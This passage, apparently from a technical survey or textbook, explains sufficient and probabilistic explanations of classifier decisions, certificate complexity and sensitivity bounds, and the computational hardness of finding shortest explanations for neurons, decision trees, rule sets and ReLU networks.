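A network has short explanations if its decisions depend on few features. If they depend on only k features, those k are sufficient for every instance, so C(f) ≤ k. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) describes a training method that enforces such a limit. At each stage, the method estimates which features most affect the remaining errors and fits a logical formula to at most K of them. It then joins the formulas with exclusive-or and compiles the result into a network. After five stages with ten features each, no explanation can need more than 50 features, however many the data contain. On functions with few relevant features, the method beat conventionally trained networks of the same depth and width in several settings with little data, but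 lost to them in others.

Low sensitivity also gives a bound, because C(f) is at most about 2.5 · s(f)⁵. But s(f) is the largest sensitivity of any instance, and most research on neural networks uses the average over all instances. The two can be very different, as these functions on 100 features show:

| Function | Average sensitivity | s(f) | C(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 100 | 100 |
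| Copy the first feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least 51 on | 8.0 | 51 | 51 |
| Exactly 50 on | 15.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 100 |

AND has by far the lowest average sensitivity but the highest possible C(f). A low average still limits how many instances need every feature. Each such instance has sensitivity n, so if the average is a, at most a fraction a/n of all instances can be of this kind. For "exactly 50 on", this limit is 16 percent, twice the true share.

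Ghoukasian and Kratsios relate their method to work by Ehud Friedgut, who proved in 1998 that a function with low average sensitivity agrees on most instances with a function of few features. Agreement on most instances does not limit the worst-case explanation length, even when the simpler function is a shallow decision tree. Suppose a network on 100 features makes the same decisions as a tree of depth 10, except at one instance z. The tree tests at most 10 features on z's path. Flipping any one of the other features leaves the tree's decision unchanged but changes the network's decision, because the two agree everywhere except at z. A sufficient explanation of the network's decision at z must therefore include all of these untested features, of which there are at least 90.

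The exception adds at most one feature to the explanation of any other instance. We can fix the features on the instance's path through the tree and, if z follows the same path, one more feature on which the instance differs from z, for a total of at most 11. A test on random instances would almost certainly miss z, so only a proof that the network and the tree always agree can guarantee a limit of 10.

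### Real-valued inputs

Many networks take continuous inputs, such as incomes or pixel brightnesses. The definition of a sufficient set still applies once we specify which values the features outside the set may take. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes between letting those features take any value and letting them vary only within a certain distance of the instance.

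This choice can greatly change the length of an explanation, even for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 scores and approves an applicant when the total is at least 50. An applicant who scores 0.6 on each has a total of 60, so the scores outside the explanation can fall by a total of at most 10 without changing the decision.

| How far each free score can move | Shortest explanation |
|---|---|
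| Up to 0.1 | 0 |
| Up to 0.2 | 50 |
| Anywhere between 0 and 1 | 84 |
| To any real number | 100 |

In the last row, one free score can make the total as low as we like. The same holds for every neuron whose features can take any real value, so a sufficient explanation of any of its decisions must include every feature with a nonzero weight.

Restricting the range does not improve the worst case here. An applicant who scores 0.5 on everything has a total of exactly 50, and even the smallest decrease in any score leads to a refusal, so the explanation needs all 100 scores however small the permitted changes are. If the scores could only be 0 or 1, the same neuron would never need more than 51. With real-valued features, an instance can lie exactly on the boundary while a change in any one feature can still move it across.

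Part of the Boolean theory carries over. If we define a counterfactual set as a minimal set of features for which some new values alter the decision, the same proof shows that C(f,x) is still the size of a smallest hitting set for these sets. The proof of Huang's theorem does not carry over directly, because it counts neighbouring corners of a cube. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) similarly argues that average sensitivity does not readily extend to real-valued inputs, and proposes a measure based on random noise instead.

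A computer can check whether a set of fixed features is sufficient for a relu network, even though the free features have infinitely many settings. Once we specify which hidden units have positive totals, the network's final total is a linear function of its inputs, so we can look for an input with the other decision by solving a set of linear inequalities. There are finitely many patterns of positive units, but up to 2ᵐ for m hidden units. Bassan and colleagues use these patterns to extend results on the difficulty of finding shortest explanations from Boolean to continuous inputs.

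### What training finds

A network may be able to represent a function that training never reaches. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) describes a network with four hidden units that computes the parity of three features, but training did not produce this solution in the paper's experiments.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that a common type of training fails on large parities. The training starts from random weights in a network with one hidden layer and uses gradient descent. Each step adjusts the weights in the direction that most improves the score, with some random noise added. The adjustment depends on how strongly parity correlates with the on-off pattern of each hidden unit. For random weights, this correlation is exponentially small in the number of relevant features, so the noise determines nearly all of the change in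 the weights. With 2,000 features, 2,000 hidden units, 10,000 steps and noise of standard deviation 1, their theorem limits the score to about 10⁻⁴⁸ with overwhelming probability, where a perfect network would score 1.

Neural networks can learn small parities. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained feedforward networks on parities of a randomly chosen half of the features. With 8,000 examples, the networks reliably learned parities on 16 features, eight of them relevant, although the examples covered only about an eighth of the possible instances. With ten times as many examples, they learned parities on 22 features, 11 of them relevant. If a network has learned such a parity exactly, a sufficient explanation of any of its decisions must include all 8 or 11 relevant features. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem does not apply to parities this small, and Paren also used a different training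 algorithm from the one the theorem covers.

Neural networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, drew random weights 100 million times for networks with seven Boolean inputs. They measured the complexity of the function each network computed by how well its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. After training on half the instances, the networks with the stronger bias typically learned a function simpler than the target.

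A function can be simple in this sense and still need long explanations. The outputs of AND on seven features are 127 zeros and a single 1, a list that compresses very well, but explaining the output of 1 requires all seven features. The bias may even favour such functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that random networks favour functions with the same output on nearly all inputs, and that this tendency grows with the number of ReLU layers when the layers are very wide.

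Rare decisions always need fairly long explanations. Suppose a classifier outputs yes on a fraction p of all instances. An explanation with k features covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the instances, and the classifier must output yes on all of them. So 2⁻ᵏ ≤ p, and k is at least log₂(1/p). If the classifier outputs yes on one instance in a million, every explanation of a yes needs at least 20 features.

The most direct evidence on sensitivity concerns transformers, the architecture behind large language models. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied how sensitivity varies across all inputs of a given length. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many long inputs on which no single change alters the decision. A random Boolean function has at least one such input with a probability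 of only about 63 percent. In their experiments, the sensitivities of random transformers were heavily skewed towards zero, and the skew persisted after training. The trained transformers learned majority but not parity.

This preference for low sensitivity is not a preference for short explanations. Kövér and colleagues' theorem also rules out copying the first feature when inputs are long enough, because every input to that function has sensitivity 1. Yet one feature explains any of the function's decisions. The theorem does not rule out majority, whose decisions need explanations with about half the features. At moderate lengths, Kövér and colleagues' transformers learned both functions. An input with sensitivity zero may still need an explanation with n − 1 features, as in the earlier example of the parity function with one reversed output.

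The strength of the bias depends on the architecture and the task. Paren's transformers handled noisy labels better than the feedforward networks but had more trouble with large parities, although the two also differed in size and training settings. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) tested transformers on 3,200 random functions with few relevant features, using training data with noisy features. The transformers tended to do worse the more the true function's sensitivity exceeded that of the best predictor for the noisy data. Teney (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found that ReLU units are close to optimal for classifying images, but units with a weaker bias toward simple functions work better on tabular data. Loan records are tabular, so a lender may get better accuracy from a network with less of this bias.

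We can also train a network directly to produce short explanations. Bassan and colleagues give a network a second output that selects a set of features, and train it with two extra penalties. One grows with the size of the set, and the other applies when changing the remaining features changes the prediction. In the strictest version, an algorithm searches for the new values most likely to change the prediction. This search can miss values that would change it, so we still have to verify that the selected set is sufficient.

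## Finding a shortest explanation

Even if every decision of a classifier has a short explanation, we still have to find it. How much work that takes depends on the type of model and on whether we need a shortest explanation or will accept any abductive explanation.

### Dropping features one at a time

We can find an abductive explanation by starting with all n features and dropping each one in turn if the remaining features are still sufficient. This deletion algorithm takes n sufficiency checks. No feature needs a second check, because if a set is not sufficient without some feature, none of its subsets is sufficient without that feature either.

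The order in which we try to drop features determines which explanation we get. Suppose the rule is x₁ OR (x₂ AND … AND xₙ) and every feature of the instance is 1. If we try x₁ first, we can drop it because the other features guarantee a yes, but then we have to keep all n − 1 of them. If we try any other feature first, we can drop every feature except x₁. With 100 features, the explanation has 99 features in the first case and one in the second.

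Some order always leads to a shortest explanation. We would have to try all the features outside that explanation first, but we do not know in advance which ones they are. In this example a random order works 99 times out of 100, so a few repetitions would be enough. For other rules, a random order works far less often.

The rule is monotone, so the long explanation is no longer than C(f). If x₁ is 0 and the other features are 1, explaining the yes does take n − 1 features. Without monotonicity, the deletion algorithm can return explanations much longer than any decision needs. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the multiplexer. If all 1,024 data features are 1 and the algorithm tries the ten address features first, it drops all ten and then has to keep every data feature, although 11 features are enough to explain any decision.

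Listing all the explanations and choosing the shortest is rarely possible. If the payment monitor has 50 separate rules of three conditions each, and a payment meets none of the conditions, an explanation consists of one failed condition per rule. There are then 3⁵⁰ explanations, or about 7 × 10²³. In this example they all have 50 features, but in general we would not know their lengths without checking them.

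A program can sometimes store such a collection without listing every member, by using a decision diagram that shares the parts many prime implicants have in common. The diagram may still become very large. *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* (Liem and Dubslaff, 2026) builds on a method that works through one feature at a time. Let f₀ and f₁ be the functions obtained from f by fixing a feature at 0 and at 1. The prime implicants of f that do not mention the feature are those of "f₀ AND f₁". Those that require it to be 0 come from the prime implicants of f₀ that are not also prime implicants of "f₀ AND f₁", and those that require it to be 1 come from f₁ in the same way.

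### An exact method

C(f,x) is the size of a smallest hitting set for the counterfactual sets of x, and this suggests an algorithm that does not need to know all of those sets at the start. It keeps a list of the counterfactual sets found so far, which is empty at first, and repeats two steps:

1. Find a smallest set H that shares a feature with every set on the list.
2. Check whether H is sufficient. If it is, stop. If not, the check gives an instance that agrees with x on H but gets the other decision. Reduce the differences between that instance and x to a counterfactual set, and add it to the list.

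When the algorithm stops, H is a shortest explanation. Any sufficient set must share a feature with every counterfactual set, including those on the list, so it cannot be smaller than H. The algorithm eventually stops because each new counterfactual set shares no feature with H, so it cannot already be on the list. Before it stops, the size of H is a lower bound on C(f,x). The deletion algorithm gives an upper bound, so if we interrupt the search, we still know how far its explanation might be from the shortest.

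For x₁ OR (x₂ AND … AND xₙ) with every feature at 1, the counterfactual sets are the pairs that contain x₁ and one other feature. The first check shows that the empty set is not sufficient and might give the pair x₁, x₂. If we then choose x₂ as the hitting set, the next check gives another pair containing x₁. Now x₁ is the only feature in both pairs, and it is sufficient, so three checks are enough however large n is.

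Other decisions need a list too long to build. One example is the earlier applicant who fails all 100 checks when approval requires 51 passes. The shortest explanation has 50 features, so the algorithm can't stop until its list rules out every set of 49. Each set of 49 leaves out exactly 51 features, and only the group of those 51 can rule it out. The list must therefore contain every counterfactual set, about 10²⁹ in total. However, this lender's rule is a single neuron, and there is a much faster method for neurons.

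### Checking and searching

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that efficient algorithms can answer. A question is in NP if every yes answer has short evidence that an efficient algorithm can check, and in coNP if every no answer does.

For any model that we can evaluate efficiently, deciding whether a given set of features is sufficient is in coNP, because a single instance that matches the original on those features but gets a different decision proves that the set is not sufficient. Deciding whether there is a sufficient set with at most k features is in Σ₂ᵖ, which contains coNP, because the set itself is the evidence for a yes and checking it is a coNP problem.

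A problem is hard for a class if we can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, in which case no efficient algorithm solves an NP-hard or coNP-hard problem. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than anything in NP or coNP.

The table combines results on neurons, trees and networks by Barceló and colleagues with results on rule sets and votes from *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, by Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues. The last column refers to the problem of deciding whether an explanation with at most k features exists.

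| Model | Check a set | Find an abductive explanation | Find a shortest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Rule set, three conditions per rule | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Majority vote of small trees | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

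### Single neurons, with and without abstention

To explain a yes from a neuron, we first compute the lowest total it could have if every feature were free. We then compute how much fixing each feature at its value in the instance would raise that lowest total. Finally, we fix the features in order of this gain, largest first, until the lowest total reaches the threshold.

Suppose the weights are 6, 4, 3, −5 and −2, the threshold is 2, and the first, second and fifth features are on. The total is 8, so the decision is yes. With every feature free, the lowest total is −7, so we need a gain of at least 9 to reach the threshold. Fixing the first feature as on gains 6, fixing the second as on gains 4, and fixing the fourth as off gains 5. The third and fifth features already have their least favourable values, so fixing them gains nothing. The two largest gains add up to 11, so a shortest explanation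 is that the first feature is on and the fourth is off.

No explanation can be shorter, because no set of k features has a larger total gain than the k features with the largest gains. Sorting takes time proportional to n log n. When the decision is no, we lower the highest possible total in the same way.

Sorting also works for decision lists that test one feature at a time, since they are equivalent to neurons.

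*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* extends the method to linear classifiers that may abstain. Such a classifier answers yes if the total is above an upper threshold, answers no if it is below a lower one, and passes the case to a person if it is in between. For a yes or a no, sorting still gives a shortest explanation if we use the corresponding threshold. To explain an abstention, we have to show that the total can neither rise to the upper threshold nor fall to the lower one.

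Finding a shortest explanation is NP-hard when features can take any value in a range. Suppose each feature has weight 10 and a value between 0 and 1. Fixing a feature at the value v raises the lowest possible total by 10v and reduces the highest by 10(1 − v), so it narrows the range of possible totals by 10. Fixing k features narrows the range by 10k. If the thresholds require the range to narrow by exactly 10k, then k features are enough only if their values add up to one particular number. Finding k numbers with a given sum is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

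The difficulty doesn't arise with Boolean features, because fixing one either raises the lowest total or reduces the highest, never both. We can therefore sort the two groups of features separately.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* solves the real-valued case with a general optimisation program. In its tests, the program took an average of 167 milliseconds to find a shortest explanation for an abstention on a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. For the images that the classifier did label, sorting took 23 milliseconds. An earlier method, which solves a separate linear program for each feature and does not guarantee a shortest explanation, took more than a minute in both cases. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs as they grow, and the test inputs were evidently not among them.

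### Decision trees

For a decision tree, we can write the hitting-set problem out in full. For each leaf with the other decision, we list the features whose values in x differ from those on the leaf's path. A set of features is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one feature from every list. Including a feature from a leaf's list prevents any instance that agrees with x on the set from reaching that leaf. If the set includes none of them, we can reach the leaf by changing the listed features to the values on its path.

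There are no more lists than leaves, so checking a set and running the deletion algorithm are both easy, but finding a smallest hitting set is still hard. Barceló and colleagues prove this by translating another NP-complete problem into it, that of finding a small dominating set in a directed graph without cycles. A set of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside it has an edge from some vertex in it.

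Each vertex becomes a feature. We order the vertices so that every edge leads from an earlier vertex to a later one. The tree tests the features from last to first until it finds one that is off. It then tests the vertices with an edge into that vertex, and outputs yes if any of them is on and no otherwise. If all the features are on, it outputs yes. The ordering ensures that no path tests a feature twice.

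For the instance where every feature is on, each vertex has one leaf with the decision no, whose list consists of the vertex and all the vertices with an edge into it. The sets that include a feature from every list are exactly the dominating sets. An efficient algorithm for finding shortest explanations would therefore also find smallest dominating sets efficiently.

Yet it is easy to find the fewest changes that would alter a tree's decision. Barceló and colleagues work from the leaves up, computing for each node the fewest changes needed to reach a leaf with the other decision. The root's value is the r in the bound C(f,x) ≤ n − r + 1. For ReLU networks, even deciding whether k changes are enough is NP-complete.

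We can also get reasonably close to a shortest explanation of a tree's decision by repeatedly choosing the feature that appears on the most remaining lists. Suppose there are m lists and a shortest explanation has c features. Those c features cover all the remaining lists, so at least one of them appears on at least 1/c of those lists. Each choice therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/c of the remaining lists, and this greedy method covers them all with at most c · ln m + 1 features. If 1,000 leaves give the other decision and a shortest explanation has 10 features, the method returns at most 70.

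If we expect a very short explanation, we can try every set of k features. A computer can check the roughly 75 million sets of five features out of 100, but there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten. A better algorithm would have a running time that is a fixed power of the input's size, multiplied by a factor that depends only on k. Ordyniak and colleagues show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, because the problem is W[2]-hard when k is the parameter, and researchers believe that no W[2]-hard problem has one.

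Other restrictions do help. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is tractable when one of the two decisions has few leaves. If only m leaves have the other decision, two features that appear on the same lists are interchangeable, so there are at most 2ᵐ kinds of feature to choose from. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm for trees with a small "split number", meaning that each subtree shares few features with the rest of the tree.

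### Rule sets, votes and networks

Even the deletion algorithm is hard to run on rule sets, because checking whether a set is sufficient is itself hard. The empty set explains a yes exactly when the rule set outputs yes on every instance. To show that it doesn't, we have to find an instance that fails at least one condition of every rule. With three conditions per rule, this is the best-known form of the satisfiability problem (SAT), an NP-complete problem that asks whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. Rule sets are easier to read than most decision trees, but it is harder to find explanations of their decisions that are guaranteed to be sufficient.

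A vote among tiny trees causes the same problem. Ordyniak and colleagues show this with a translation from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. Each vertex becomes a feature. The ensemble contains:

- a tree for each unjoined pair of vertices, which votes yes unless both are on;
- a tree for each vertex, which votes yes if it is on;
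- enough trees that always vote no to make the number of yes votes needed for a majority equal to the number of unjoined pairs plus k.

Each vertex we turn on adds a yes vote, and each unjoined pair among the vertices that are on removes one. The ensemble outputs yes if the vertices that are on outnumber the unjoined pairs among them by at least k. In that case, removing one vertex from each unjoined pair leaves at least k vertices that are all joined to each other. When every vertex is off, the ensemble outputs no, and the empty set explains this decision exactly when the graph has no clique of size k. Each tree tests at most two features.

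Programs usually use a SAT solver for each sufficiency check, to search for an instance with the other decision. Solvers are often fast on practical problems, although their worst-case running time is exponential. With a solver, we can run the deletion algorithm on rule sets, ensembles and networks.

Finding a shortest explanation for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it would probably remain hard even if every call to a SAT solver took no time. To prove this hardness, Barceló and colleagues start from a DNF and one of its terms, t. Christopher Umans had proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether at most k of the conditions in t are enough to guarantee that the DNF is true. A network can compute the DNF, and we can choose an instance that satisfies t, but a short explanation might instead use the instance's values for features that t does not mention.

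The solution is to make k + 1 copies of every feature outside t. This gives k + 1 versions of the DNF, and the network outputs yes only if all of them are true. An explanation with at most k features must leave all the features outside t free in at least one version, so its conditions from t must guarantee by themselves that this version is true.

Finding even an approximately shortest explanation is hard. In *Certification with an NP oracle*, Blanc and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, which ReLU networks can imitate. For every ε > 0, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to distinguish decisions that have an explanation with at most k features from those whose explanations all have more than k · n^(1−ε). Unless the classifier is constant, the whole instance, with all its n features, is an explanation within a factor of n of the shortest, and no efficient method can guarantee much better than that.

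Their proof starts from a problem with two groups of features, where only the first group should count towards the explanation. We can replace each feature in the second group with the parity of a large block of new features. Fixing one of the original features then means fixing its whole block, which would make the explanation too long. Blanc and colleagues use a construction that needs fewer new features than parity, which brings the exponent close to 1.

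Similar results hold for explanations that may fail with some probability. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) shows that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for circuits can approximate the size of the smallest such explanation within a factor of n^(1−α), for any α > 0. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) proves comparable hardness for trees, assuming that no algorithm solves SAT in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n). This result does not apply to guaranteed explanations of trees, for which the greedy method comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest size.

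### Missing explanations and hidden ones

Suppose a program returns an explanation with 90 features for a network's decision. Either no shorter explanation exists, which is a fact about the classifier's certificate complexity, or the program's search missed a shorter one.

An efficient program cannot always tell whether a decision has an empty explanation or only long ones. We can turn any logical formula into a classifier by replacing each variable with the parity of its own block of b new features. If the formula has the same value for every setting of its variables, the empty set explains every decision. Otherwise, a sufficient set must determine at least one variable, which takes all b features of its block, so every explanation has at least b features.

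If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always return an explanation whose size is at most some function of C(f), however fast that function grows, as Blanc and colleagues also prove. This guarantee is much weaker than finding a shortest explanation, since it would allow a million features where ten are enough. But an algorithm that met it would let us solve SAT efficiently. For a constant formula C(f) is 0, so the explanation's size could not exceed some fixed number, say 1,000. With blocks of 1,001 features, we could tell from the explanation's length whether the formula was constant. If it was, one evaluation would tell us whether it was true or false.

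Lower bounds such as sensitivity and block sensitivity can prove that no short explanation exists, but they may be far below C(f,x), as they are for the applicant who fails all 100 checks. Even for decision trees, deciding whether every explanation has more than k features is coNP-complete, so a short proof may not always exist.

### Monotone classifiers

For a monotone classifier, the deletion algorithm never returns more than C(f) features, and each sufficiency check takes one evaluation. To check whether a set is sufficient for a yes decision, we keep its features at their values in x, turn off all the others, and see whether the decision is still yes. We can do this without knowing how the classifier works, as long as we can evaluate it on instances of our choice.

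Dana Angluin devised this version of the deletion algorithm, which takes about n evaluations. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc and colleagues show that any method that moves through the instances by changing one feature at a time needs a number of evaluations proportional to n, even when C(f) = 1. They also give a method that avoids this limit and takes on the order of k⁸ · log n evaluations, where k is a known upper bound on C(f). In *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, Gupta and Manoj (2022) reduce this to C(f) · log n, which matches a lower bound that Blanc and colleagues proved.

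The algorithm uses binary search. To explain a yes, we start with every feature off and imagine turning on the features of x that are 1, in a fixed order, until the decision becomes yes. Turning on more features never changes a yes to a no, so binary search finds the feature at which the decision changes. We keep that feature on, discard the features after it, and repeat with the features before it. We stop when the features we have kept are enough for a yes. For a classifier with a million features and C(f) = 20, the algorithm evaluates the classifier at most 420 times.

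For the neuron with weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and threshold 8, with every feature on, the running totals from the lightest feature up are 1, 3, 6 and 10. The feature with weight 4 takes the total past the threshold, so we keep it. Starting again from 4, adding the features with weights 1, 2 and 3 gives 5, 7 and 10, so we keep the one with weight 3. The kept features now total 7, and adding the one with weight 1 reaches 8. The resulting explanation has three features, with weights 4, 3 and 1. That is the worst case for this neuron, although the features with weights 5 and 4 would have been enough for this instance.

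Finding a shortest explanation for the instance itself can take vastly more work. Gupta and Manoj define a rule that outputs yes if more than k features are on, or if the only features on are those in a secret group of k. When all the features are on, the secret group is the only explanation with k features, and every other explanation has k + 1. Someone who can only evaluate the rule must test half of all the groups of k features to have an even chance of finding the secret one. With 100 features and k = 50, binary search finds an explanation with at most 51 features in about 400 evaluations, but an even chance of finding the one with 50 takes about 5 × 10²⁸ evaluations.

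Blanc and colleagues show that if a classifier is not monotone, the number of evaluations needed to find a short explanation from evaluations alone grows at least as fast as 2ᵏ. The same is true for a monotone classifier if we see its decisions only on randomly drawn instances.

### With an NP oracle

An NP oracle is an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step, like an idealised SAT solver. *Certification with an NP oracle* gives an efficient randomised algorithm that uses this oracle to find an explanation of size at most on the order of C(f)⁵ for any circuit and any instance. Unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms, no efficient algorithm can guarantee this without the oracle.

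The algorithm first searches for a small set of features that determines the decision when fixed at suitable values, which need not be their values in x. It measures each feature's "balanced influence", the probability that flipping the feature changes the decision on a random instance that is equally likely to get a yes or a no. It then fixes the feature with the largest balanced influence at a random value and repeats until the decision is constant, which usually takes on the order of C(f)⁴ steps.

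Balancing matters when one decision is rare. For an AND of 100 features, nearly every instance gets a no, and changing one feature of a randomly drawn instance almost never changes the decision. Drawing at random from only the instances that get a yes is difficult in general and is one of the tasks that require the oracle.

The algorithm then sets the chosen features to their values in x and repeats with the features that remain free. Every explanation of a yes shares a feature with every explanation of a no, so each round makes progress for the same reason as in the proof that D(f) ≤ C₀(f) · C₁(f). About 2C(f) rounds are enough to explain the decision on x.

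A fifth-power bound is weak for small classifiers, but it can be a large improvement over the deletion algorithm. In a multiplexer with 30 address features, every decision has an explanation with 31 features, but the deletion algorithm may return one with more than a billion. The fifth power of 31 is about 29 million, though the theorem also allows a constant factor. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm with an NP oracle could reduce the size to a constant multiple of C(f).

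The oracle helps only because the guarantee is stated in terms of C(f), the worst case over all instances. Approximating C(f,x), the shortest length for the given instance x, is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Computing C(f) exactly seems harder still. To confirm that C(f) ≤ k, we have to show that for every instance there is a set of at most k features that fixes the decision for all values of the other features. Nobody has proved that the problem is as hard as these three alternating quantifiers suggest.

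### One set of features for many decisions

Choosing one set of features for a whole dataset can be easier than explaining a single decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* compares the two tasks in a framework that covers both guaranteed explanations and those with a chance of error. For a whole dataset, it scores a set of features by how well the set determines the decision on average. Adding a feature never lowers this average, and the increase is at least as large when the set already contains more features. Neither property holds for the corresponding score of a single decision.

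Because of these properties, an efficient algorithm can find a feature set for the whole dataset that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped, even when the model is a neural network or an ensemble of trees. For a fixed dataset, it can also come within a constant factor of the smallest possible set. The paper proves that no bounded approximation is possible for single decisions in its general framework, even under simple assumptions.

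A set that works for many decisions may have to be much larger than the explanation of any one of them. A set that guarantees a classifier's decision on every instance must include all the relevant features. For the multiplexer with 10 address features, that means 1,034 features, while 11 are enough to explain any one decision.

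## Allowing a small chance of error

A sufficient set must preserve the decision for every setting of the other features, including settings that rarely occur. If a set only has to preserve the decision most of the time, it can be much smaller. For some decisions, however, allowing errors doesn't make the smallest set any smaller, and for most kinds of model it makes that set harder to find.

### Majority, parity and AND

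Let δ be a probability. A set S of features is a probabilistic explanation of the decision on x if

Pr[f(z) = f(x)] ≥ δ,

where z has the same values as x on S and random values on the other features. Most of the theory tosses a fair coin for each free feature. The probability is then the share of the instances matching x on S that get the same decision. We use fair coins here unless stated otherwise. With δ = 1, S is a sufficient set in the original sense.

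A majority classifier on 101 features says yes when at least 51 of them are 1. For the instance where every feature is 1, a guaranteed explanation needs 51 features. If we fix k features and set the rest by fair coin tosses, the decision is still yes when at least 51 − k of the 101 − k tosses give 1. For k = 15, that means at least 36 of 86 tosses, which has a probability of 94.7 percent. For k = 16, it means at least 35 of 85, with a probability of 95.9 percent. So 16 features are enough for δ = 0.95.

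| δ | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features needed | 13 | 16 | 21 | 27 | 51 |

Allowing a small chance of error shortens the explanation more as the number of features grows. Fixing k features at 1 raises the expected number of 1s by k/2, while the number of 1s among m coins typically differs from its average by about ½√m. For a given δ, the number of features needed is therefore proportional to √n. With 10,001 features, 164 are enough for δ = 0.95, compared with 5,001 for certainty.

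Majority on 101 features outputs yes when at least 51 features equal 1, and any 16 of those explain the yes at this level. This holds even when exactly 51 features equal 1 and changing any one of them would reverse the decision. A borderline instance can therefore have the same explanation as a clear one.

As we saw, parity requires all n features at every instance for any δ above ½, so accepting a smaller chance of error doesn't shorten its explanations. AND also requires all n features for such δ, but only at the instance where every feature is 1. If we leave j features free there, the output is 1 with probability 2⁻ʲ, so when n = 100, even δ = 0.01 requires fixing 94 features. At every other instance the output is 0. A random instance gets a 0 with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the empty set is enough unless δ is extremely close to 1.

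A free feature decides the outcome less often for majority than for parity or AND. Suppose S leaves feature i free, and let q be the probability that flipping i changes the decision when we draw the free features at random. We can group the matching instances into pairs that differ only in i. In a fraction q of the pairs, the two decisions differ and one of them is wrong, so the chance of error is at least q/2. With one free feature, q is 1 for both parity and AND. For majority with 16 features fixed at 1, q is about 2 percent.

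A small q does not guarantee a small error, because the decision may simply be rare. If a classifier outputs yes on a fraction p of all instances, guaranteeing a yes takes at least log₂(1/p) features, as we saw. When only a share δ of the matching instances has to get a yes, the same argument gives, for a set of k features,

k ≥ log₂(1/p) − log₂(1/δ).

The last term is less than 1 when δ is above ½, so allowing errors lowers the earlier bound for rare decisions by less than one feature. If one instance in a million is classified as yes, explaining a yes with δ = 0.95 still takes at least 20 features.

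Allowing a small chance of error shortens explanations most when a decision depends mainly on a few features. The neuron with one weight of 1,000, 999 weights of 1 and a threshold of 1,250 needs 251 features to guarantee a yes. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* shows that fixing the heavy feature alone preserves the yes with a probability above 0.999999, because when coin flips set the other 999 features, at least 250 of them are almost always 1.

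The size can also change sharply with δ. For majority on 1,000,001 features, the empty set preserves a yes with probability exactly ½, but reaching δ = 0.51 requires 26 features. The same paper proves that for any two values of δ, there are neurons whose smallest set is larger at the higher value by a factor that grows almost as fast as √n. A lender who accepts a slightly lower δ may therefore be able to give a much shorter explanation.

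### Why dropping features one at a time can fail

The deletion algorithm relies on a sufficient set staying sufficient when we add features to it, but adding a feature can lower the probability of the decision. Under the loan rule, which requires three passes out of five, a random applicant is approved with probability ½. If we fix the deposit check as a fail, the probability drops to 5/16. So for an approved applicant without a deposit, adding that fact makes the explanation worse.

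*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an example in which the deletion algorithm gets stuck. The classifier has three features and outputs yes unless exactly two of them are 1. For the instance where all three are 1, the probabilities are:

| Features fixed at 1 | None | Any one | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 5/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

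With δ = 5/8, the algorithm starts with three features, finds that dropping any one of them lowers the probability to ½, and returns all three. This set is locally minimal, meaning that we cannot drop any single feature, but it is not minimal, because the empty set is enough, with a probability of 5/8.

For guaranteed explanations of a decision tree, the deletion algorithm quickly finds a minimal set. The paper proves that when some error is allowed, no efficient algorithm can find a minimal set for every δ unless P = NP. Finding a smallest set is also NP-hard for every fixed δ. Both problems become tractable for trees with a small split number.

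Minimal sets are also easy to find for monotone trees. To explain a yes from a monotone classifier, we can drop all the features with value 0 at once, since the features with value 1 guarantee the yes. Fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability of a yes, so the deletion algorithm works on the remaining features. For a tree, we can compute each probability by adding the probabilities of the leaves that output yes.

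### The cost of finding a smallest set

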